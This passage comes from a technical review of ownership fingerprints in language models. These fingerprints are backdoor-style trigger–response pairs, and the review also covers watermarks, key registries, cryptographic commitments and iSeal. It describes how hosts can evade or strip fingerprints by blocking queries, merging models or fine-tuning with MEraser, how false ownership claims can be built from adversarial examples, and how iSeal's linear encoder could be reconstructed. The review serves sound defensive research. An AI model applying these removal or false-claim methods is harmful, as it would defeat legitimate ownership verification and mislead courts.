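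A publisher with many keys can recognise its model even if most of the keys fail. With 128 Chain and Hash fingerprints and a 95% failure rate per query, about six would still produce the correct response. Russinovich and colleagues assume that an unrelated model gives each correct response by chance once in 1,000 tries. If the publisher required four matches out of 128, an unrelated model would reach that threshold about once in 100,000 tests. The host's model would reach it about 89% of the time, provided the keys fail independently, so the host would escape detection only about 11% of the time.

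Looser matching raises the chance rate. The assumed rate applies to answers that begin with the response, and a word like "Every" is much more likely to appear somewhere in an answer than at the start. A publisher would have to measure the new rate on unrelated models before relying on this calculation.

Extra queries help the publisher less with Perinucleus under its usual test, which assumes that an unrelated model could match up to a third of the responses. Gloaguen and colleagues required about 401 matches out of 1,024 in their version of the test. A host that blocks more than two-thirds of the responses would therefore go undetected however many queries the publisher sent.

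Pooling works best for the domain watermark. After the attack by Nasery and colleagues, a typical answer still had a signal that would appear by chance one time in 20, or a $Z$ of 1.64. If the publisher joins $k$ answers of that strength, $Z$ grows by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$. Ten answers would give

$$1.64 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 5.2$$

which an unmarked model would reach about once in ten million tests. The 65% failure rate, which counts each query separately, therefore makes the watermark look weaker than it is.

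Gloaguen and colleagues detected the watermark using 1,000 queries, which cost roughly $0.20. Detection worked for all 25 of the common deployment methods they tried and against five attacks aimed at their scheme. About 50 queries were enough even when a program designed to remove such watermarks rewrote the answers. They did not test a host that had learned part of the green lists.

Many queries on one subject may also reveal the subject to the host, which could then refuse to answer questions about it. If the subject is the French language, refusing would drive away many customers. Blocking a narrower subject would drive away fewer customers, but the subject would be harder for the host to discover.

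### Defeating a fingerprint without finding the key

Some attacks work even if the host never recognises a key. Fu, Peng and colleagues combined a fingerprinted model with two others that had different fingerprints (*Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, ACL, July 2026). Only one of the three models was trained to give a particular fingerprint response, so the other two can outvote it. One way of combining the models suppressed every fingerprint response from Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain and Hash and Implicit Fingerprint. Another suppressed 98%, 100% and 78% respectively. The combined models generally performed as well as the fingerprinted model or better.

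This requires the host to have other models of similar quality, and Nasery and colleagues assume it does not. Several of the fingerprinted models in the study were older and probably weaker than their two partners. The result is therefore more worrying for the publisher of an average model than for the publisher of a model with no equal.

Further training can also remove a fingerprint. In *MEraser*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) reduced the fingerprint success rate from 100% to zero in three models and for three schemes: Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain and Hash, and the undertrained tokens of Cai and colleagues. They did this with fewer than 1,000 training examples and without knowing the keys. Removing Instructional Fingerprinting damaged the models somewhat, raising their perplexity on ordinary text to between 1.5 and 2.1 times its previous level. Removing the other two schemes lowered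 it. Fu and colleagues add that MEraser needs different training settings for each scheme, which are hard to choose without knowing which scheme the publisher used.

### Four recommendations for key design

Nasery and colleagues make four recommendations, each of which answers one of the weaknesses they exploited:

1. Verification queries should look like ordinary user queries.
2. The response should not stand out in the model's output probabilities.
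3. Verification should not depend on the model repeating a memorised text exactly.
4. Fingerprints should be independent of one another, and nobody should be able to discover them by prompting the model.

Their classification of the ten schemes shows which recommendations each one meets:

| Scheme | Ordinary queries | Inconspicuous response | No exact repetition | Independent and hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
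| Instructional Fingerprinting | No | No | No | No |
| MergePrint | No | No | No | Yes |
| Perinucleus | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chain and Hash | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Implicit Fingerprint | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| FPEdit | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| EditMF | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| RoFL, ProFLingo | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Domain watermark | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Some of these entries are generous. Chain and Hash meets the first recommendation only when its keys are natural questions rather than random tokens. Its "yes" in the last column is also doubtful, because *KinGuard* reports that token forcing detected its fingerprint in 50% of cases. FPEdit's sample key, "ML CONFERENCE", is readable but an odd thing to send a chatbot.

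No scheme meets all four recommendations, and meeting three gives little protection if the host can exploit the failure to meet the fourth. RoFL and ProFLingo fail only the recommendation on wording, yet the host stopped all their queries.

The recommendations are also hard to combine. Ordinary-looking queries tend to be easier to guess, and inconspicuous responses are more likely to disappear in fine-tuning. The domain watermark avoids this loss by pooling weak evidence from many answers, but this works only because all the answers share one secret signal, which goes against the fourth recommendation.

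## Proving ownership without giving the key away: registries, commitments and iSeal

Suppose a publisher has trained ten keys into a model and needs two correct responses to prove a claim. It finds a company that uses the model, sends it two of the keys, and shows the result to a judge. The company now has both keys. It can train its copy to answer them normally and share them with anyone else who holds the model. The publisher therefore has eight keys left for its next dispute, and none after five disputes.

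A convincing proof of ownership has to show that the claimant chose the key before seeing the suspect's model, and that unrelated models would not give the same response. A publisher that keeps its keys secret and only announces that the suspect's model passed the test shows neither, because it could have invented the test afterwards. For example, it could ask a competitor's model for the capital of Peru, receive "Lima", and claim that this had always been its secret fingerprint.

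Most of the proposed remedies protect the key when the publisher presents its evidence, but not when it queries the host.

### Depositing keys with a registry

In *Instructional Fingerprinting*, Xu and colleagues propose that publishers deposit their keys with a trusted third party when they release a model. With the adapter variant, the publisher also deposits the adapter, a private component that the fingerprint needs to work. Under this scheme, users would treat an ownership claim from an unregistered publisher as forged.

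The team considers a dishonest publisher that wants to claim a competitor's newer model. With full fine-tuning, the danger is that the publisher registers a key so generic that any model might give the required answer. The team expects such a claim to be hard to refute and wants the registry to reject generic keys, but does not say how. The registry could test each proposed key on several unrelated models, which would catch the question about Peru.

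With the adapter variant, the dishonest publisher has three options. It could combine its old adapter with the competitor's embeddings, but in a test with a LLaMA2 adapter and GPT-J's embeddings, the response did not appear. It could instead train a new adapter that makes the competitor's model answer the old key, and blame the differences between the two models on later fine-tuning. Or it could do the same with the competitor's base model. The registry blocks the last two options because a newly trained adapter would almost certainly differ from the deposited one.

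The GPT-J test used an adapter that the team had trained honestly. In an adapter test, the claimant supplies everything except the suspect's embeddings, so a dishonest publisher could try to train an adapter that gives the response with many different sets of embeddings. It could then deposit this adapter and wait for a competitor to release a model. To guard against this, the registry would have to test every deposited adapter with embeddings from unrelated models.

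A registry also keeps many publishers' secrets in one place. Xu and colleagues concede that someone with a leaked adapter could search for the keys by trying many combinations of embeddings, though they expect this to take a lot of computation. But finding some input that activates the fingerprint would take few tries, since about one similar input in 11 works with the adapter attached.

If the registry can get the suspect's embeddings, it can run the adapter test on its own computers and announce only the result. Neither the suspect nor the public then learns the keys, so the registry can reuse the same ten keys in every dispute. If the suspect offers only a query interface, the registry has to send the keys to the host and loses this advantage.

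The team admits that setting up a fair and transparent third party is often harder than the verification itself. It suggests that voluntary commitments, regulation or law could provide the necessary trust.

### Committing to keys before release

A publisher can also prove that it chose a key early by publishing a commitment, a value that fixes the key without revealing it. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) compares this to locking a secret in a vault and giving the vault to someone else. The commitment is "hiding" because the receiver cannot look inside the vault, and "binding" because the sender can no longer change the contents.

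To commit to a key $x$, the publisher picks a random string $r$ and publishes

$$c = \mathrm{Com}(x, r)$$

In a simple version, the commitment $c$ is a hash of the key $x$ and the random string $r$ joined together. In a dispute, the publisher reveals $x$ and $r$, and anyone can recompute $c$. To cheat, the publisher would need to find a different key and random string with the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. The random string stops anyone from finding the key by hashing likely questions until one matches.

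Adi and colleagues applied this to image classifiers. Their keys were 100 abstract images, each with a randomly chosen label such as "automobile". They included these images in the training of classifiers with 10, 100 and 1,000 possible labels. The marked classifiers gave the chosen label for all 100 images, while unmarked ones did so for seven, one and none, respectively. Marking changed accuracy on ordinary images by less than half a percentage point.

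The owner commits to every image and every label separately and publishes the commitments on a bulletin board with reliable dates, such as a blockchain. To check a claim, a judge goes through three steps:

1. Confirm that the labels are wrong, so that an accurate model would not give them anyway.
2. Open the commitments and check that they match the images and labels.
3. Run the suspect model on the images and count how often it gives the committed label.

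This scheme is privately verifiable, meaning that it works as long as the judge is honest and does not pass on the images.

### How many proofs a set of keys supports

The simplest way to allow repeated public proofs is to train several sets of keys into the model and open a different one in each dispute. A publisher that has $n$ keys and opens $m$ per dispute can prove its claim

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n}{m} \right\rfloor$$

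times. The 100 images would make ten sets of ten. If an unmarked classifier with ten labels answered at random, it would match at least nine images in a set about once in 110 million tests, so even small sets give strong evidence.

The limit is the number of keys that a model can hold without losing accuracy. For Perinucleus fingerprints, that number is in the tens of thousands.

Disclosing some keys is safe only if they reveal nothing about the others. Adi and colleagues chose their images and labels at random for this reason. But a disclosed dialogue in *CTCC* could reveal the rule behind keys the publisher has not yet written.

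With Chain and Hash, a publisher cannot reveal keys one at a time, because each hash covers the whole question set. A single proof exposes all ten questions, even though two correct answers are enough. Russinovich and colleagues present their method as needing no trusted third party, and anyone can repeat the calculation. A publisher could limit the damage by dividing its keys among several chains and disclosing one chain per dispute. It should also commit to the chains before release, to show that it did not search for questions that fit the suspect's model.

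### What zero-knowledge proofs could add

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here, the publisher would prove that the suspect model gives the committed labels to nearly all the committed images. It could repeat the proof as often as it liked because nobody would see the images.

The judge's first step is difficult because a person has to look at the images to confirm that their labels are wrong. Adi and colleagues solve this with a technique called cut-and-choose. The owner commits to four times as many images as the scheme requires, say 400 instead of 100. A hash of all the commitments then selects about half of them, and the owner opens these for anyone to inspect.

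When committing to the images, the owner cannot predict which ones will be opened, so each correctly labelled image has a 50% chance of being exposed. The chance of getting more than 100 such images past the inspection is below $2^{-100}$, or about one in $10^{30}$. The owner trains only the unopened images into the model, so the inspection reveals none of the working keys.

A prompt to a language model usually has no single correct answer, so a judge usually cannot call a response wrong. The judge could instead send the opened keys to unrelated models and check that none of them gives the same response.

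The proof also requires the suspect's weights, because it covers how the model computes an answer from a hidden input. A publisher could use it against a copy posted online, but not against a host that offers only a query interface. Sending the query would reveal the key to the host, even if the proof kept it hidden from the judge.

The amount of computation is another obstacle. Adi and colleagues left finding a practically efficient proof as an open problem, even for the 18-layer image network in their experiments. A language model with seven billion weights performs roughly 700 billion multiplications to process a key of 100 tokens, several hundred times as many as that network needs for a full-size image. The proof has to cover every multiplication for every key. Proof systems have become faster since 2018, but proving a calculation still takes far more work than doing it, and the publisher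 needs a new proof for each suspect model. For a publisher with thousands of spare keys, opening a hundred of them would be much simpler.

A non-replicable backdoor would make such proofs unnecessary, but someone with the weights could remove the signature-based one that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed.

### False claims with an early date

A commitment shows when the claimant chose a key, but not that the key is unusual. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, exploited this gap in six schemes, including the one by Adi's team. Their dishonest claimant commits to its evidence before the victim's model exists. It uses adversarial examples instead of abstract images. These are ordinary pictures with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong label. Such changes often fool other classifiers too. To make this more likely, Liu and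 Zhang's team optimised each picture against up to ten additional models of its own.

The table shows results against the 2018 scheme when the claimant and the victim used different network designs and training data. A claim succeeds if the share of matching labels exceeds the judge's threshold. The usual threshold is the average score of unrelated models and genuine copies, and the strict one is the lowest score of any genuine copy.

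| Victim's model | Matching labels | Usual threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for small pictures (CIFAR-10) | 94.3% | 29.0% | 48.0% |
| Classifier for ten kinds of photograph (ImageNet) | 72.6% | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Amazon's Rekognition face service | 68.4% | 42.4% | 59.0% |

All three false claims would have succeeded even under the strict threshold. Preparing the pictures took less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor, not counting the time to train the additional models. The pictures would also pass cut-and-choose, because their labels are wrong. Adi and colleagues had proved that nobody could claim an unknown model in this way, but they assumed that the model is as accurate on the claimant's pictures as on others, which is false for adversarial examples.

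*FIT-Print* reports a similar failure. After a simple attack of this kind, unrelated models appeared about as close to the claimant's model as genuine copies did, and sometimes closer.

The experiments by Liu and colleagues cover only image models, but a false claim against a language model might not need adversarial examples. A claimant could register questions about next year's events and train its own model to give the answers it expects. No other model would give those answers at registration, but later models would learn them from the news. A registry that tested keys only on existing models would miss this, so a judge should also test them on unrelated models as recent as the suspect's model.

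Liu and colleagues suggest a similar check, in which the judge trains several independent models and rejects any evidence that would also count against them. A claimant might query these models to find a way around the check, so the team recommends limiting the number of disputes or making them expensive. Developers can also train their models to resist adversarial examples. On the small pictures, this lowered accuracy by about three points and reduced the match from 94.3% to 32.5%, which is still above the usual threshold in the table.

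A stronger remedy is to let the judge choose the keys and give them to the publisher before training. The claimant then cannot pick inputs that work on everyone's models, but the publisher has to involve the judge in every release, even if no dispute follows.

Someone who takes a model can also add their own fingerprint. When Xu and colleagues put three fingerprints into LLaMA2 7B one after another, all three survived further training. Dated records settle a dispute over ownership if the original publisher has one. Liu and colleagues' rule compares dates only if the suspect has also registered a commitment. An honest developer that never registered would have to prove its release date another way.

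### How iSeal keeps part of the secret outside the model

*iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025; AAAI 2026) combines a registry with keys that the publisher does not choose. A separate encoder scrambles texts, and the model learns to turn them back into the originals. Each scrambled text is a key, and its original is the response. The encoder never becomes part of the released model.

The registration authority begins by drawing a master secret of 32 hexadecimal digits, which allows

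$$16^{32} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{38}$$

possibilities. A function built on the SHA-256 hash turns this secret into the random weights of the encoder, a small neural network whose weights then stay fixed. In the main experiments, the encoder has two linear layers and computes

$$y = (I + W_2)(I + W_1)\,x$$

where $x$ is the original text in numerical form, $y$ is the scrambled version, $I$ leaves its input unchanged, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the random weights.

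The authority also assigns the texts, which in the main experiments are news items of about 40 words. The publisher scrambles them and trains the model to recover the originals, using the same kind of adapter as Instructional Fingerprinting. Training takes five minutes for LLaMA2 13B on one graphics processor. To test a suspect model, the judge scrambles one of the texts, sends it to the model's query interface, and compares the answer with the original. The next test uses a different text.

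The encoder provides weaker protection than standard encryption. Xiong and colleagues also tried AES, a widely used cipher, but its output has so little usable structure that the model could hardly learn to reverse it. After the same amount of training, the success rate was between 0% and 2%.

Two further components deal with hosts that alter the answer. The model learns to write each text in a Reed–Solomon code, which adds redundant symbols so that the judge can repair errors. A code that expands $n$ symbols to $N$ can correct up to

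$$t = \left\lfloor \frac{N-n}{2} \right\rfloor$$

wrong symbols. If 40 symbols become 60, for example, the judge can repair any ten.

The judge then scores the repaired text with BLEU, a machine translation measure that counts shared words and phrases. The text passes if its score exceeds a threshold set between the typical scores of marked and unmarked models. It can therefore pass even if a few words have changed, whereas it would fail if the judge required an exact match.

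The mathematical guarantee for this repair holds for substitutions but not for deletions in general. It counts a deleted word as a single error, although deleting the first word moves every later symbol by one place, so nearly all of them could be wrong. BLEU is less sensitive to position, which may help explain why iSeal also did well when the team deleted words.

### The evidence for iSeal

Xiong and colleagues report a 100% success rate on 12 models against more than ten attacks, although the paper names only 11 models and gives most of the detailed results for four. Neither fine-tuning on Alpaca nor storing the weights at lower precision removed the fingerprint from any of those four. Other attacks altered the models' answers by deleting, adding or replacing words, paraphrasing, or swapping letters for lookalikes.

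The team also simulated keys being shared after a dispute. An adversary obtained one key with its response and trained the model to unlearn the pair. Averaged over three unlearning methods, iSeal's success rate fell only from 100% to 99.8%. The two schemes it was compared with, Instructional Fingerprinting and an older method called WLM, dropped sharply within the first few rounds, and the team reports that earlier methods fell to 0% under its attacks. If unlearning one key damages the others this badly, the publisher in the opening example may have far fewer than eight working keys left.

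Guessing did not work either. The team tried random hexadecimal strings, texts scrambled with a random master secret, and texts scrambled with a secret that was almost right. None of them activated the fingerprint in any of 11 models.

The effect on ordinary performance varied. On a set of language tests, LLaMA2 13B and Amber 7B each lost one percentage point, but Mistral 7B fell from 64% to 55%.

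The sharing experiment disclosed only one pair. Over several disputes an adversary would collect more, and a linear encoder is vulnerable to this. Take an encoder that works on two numbers at a time:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

$M$ turns $(1,0)$ into $(2,1)$ and $(0,1)$ into $(1,1)$. These two pairs reveal both columns of $M$, so the adversary can scramble any other text, such as turning $(3,5)$ into $(11,8)$. An encoder that works on $d$ numbers at a time needs $d$ independent pairs, but the same method works unless the conversion to hexadecimal text loses too much detail. The host can collect pairs easily because it sees both the judge's query and the model's answer. After reconstructing the encoder, it could make thousands of keys and train the model not to decode them.

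The team's security proof does not rule this out. It assumes a linear encoder and shows that each number in the scrambled text depends on every number in the original (diffusion) and that a small change to the master secret changes most of the result (confusion). Xiong and colleagues conclude that a limited number of observations cannot reveal the encoder, but the proof gives no figure for how many would be enough. In the small example, each output also depends on both inputs, yet two observations are enough to reveal the encoder. The hash protects the master secret, but an adversary who has reconstructed the encoder does not need that secret.

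More complicated encoders also worked in the team's tests and would probably be safer, but the proof covers them only by treating them as approximately linear.

It is also unclear whether the model learns to decode scrambled texts in general or memorises the ones it was trained on. If it memorises them, the publisher can run out of unused keys here too, since it is limited to those on the authority's list. Testing the model on scrambled texts held out of training would settle this.

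A host can also spot and block long hexadecimal strings as easily as other random keys. Error correction cannot recover an answer that the host never sends, and the attacks in the paper only alter answers.

### What a court has to trust

With iSeal, a court has to trust the authority and the judge almost completely. The authority draws the master secret and assigns the texts, so a dishonest employee could leak a fingerprint or help somebody make a false claim. Both institutions also have to keep the encoder secret. The paper's main text restricts access to it, but an appendix describes it as publicly shared. If it were public, anyone could scramble likely news items with it and train the model to ignore the results.

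Commitments require less trust in institutions, since anyone can check the hash and the date. But the court still needs tests on unrelated models, because the false claims against image classifiers had valid commitments and early dates. When the suspect offers only a query interface, the court must also check that the answers come from the model that ordinary customers use, because a host that recognises the judge's queries could send them to a different model.

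The table compares the three answers, with separate rows for commitments that the publisher opens and those it proves in zero knowledge:

| Answer | Who learns the key | How often the publisher can repeat the proof | Whom or what the court must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted registry | The registry, and the host if the test uses a query interface | Without limit if the registry can test the suspect's embeddings itself; otherwise until the keys run out | The registry, to keep secrets, record dates and reject generic keys |
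| Commitments, opened | The judge, the host, and the public if the evidence is public | Five times with ten keys and two per dispute | The dates, the hash function and the tests on unrelated models |
| Commitments, with a zero-knowledge proof | Nobody besides the publisher | Without limit, but only with the suspect's weights | The dates, the proof system, the tests on unrelated models, and that the weights are the ones in use |
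| iSeal | The authority and the judge; the host sees each key they send | At most once per registered text if the model has memorised them, and fewer times if the host reconstructs the encoder | The authority and the judge, to keep the encoder and texts secret and to test fairly |
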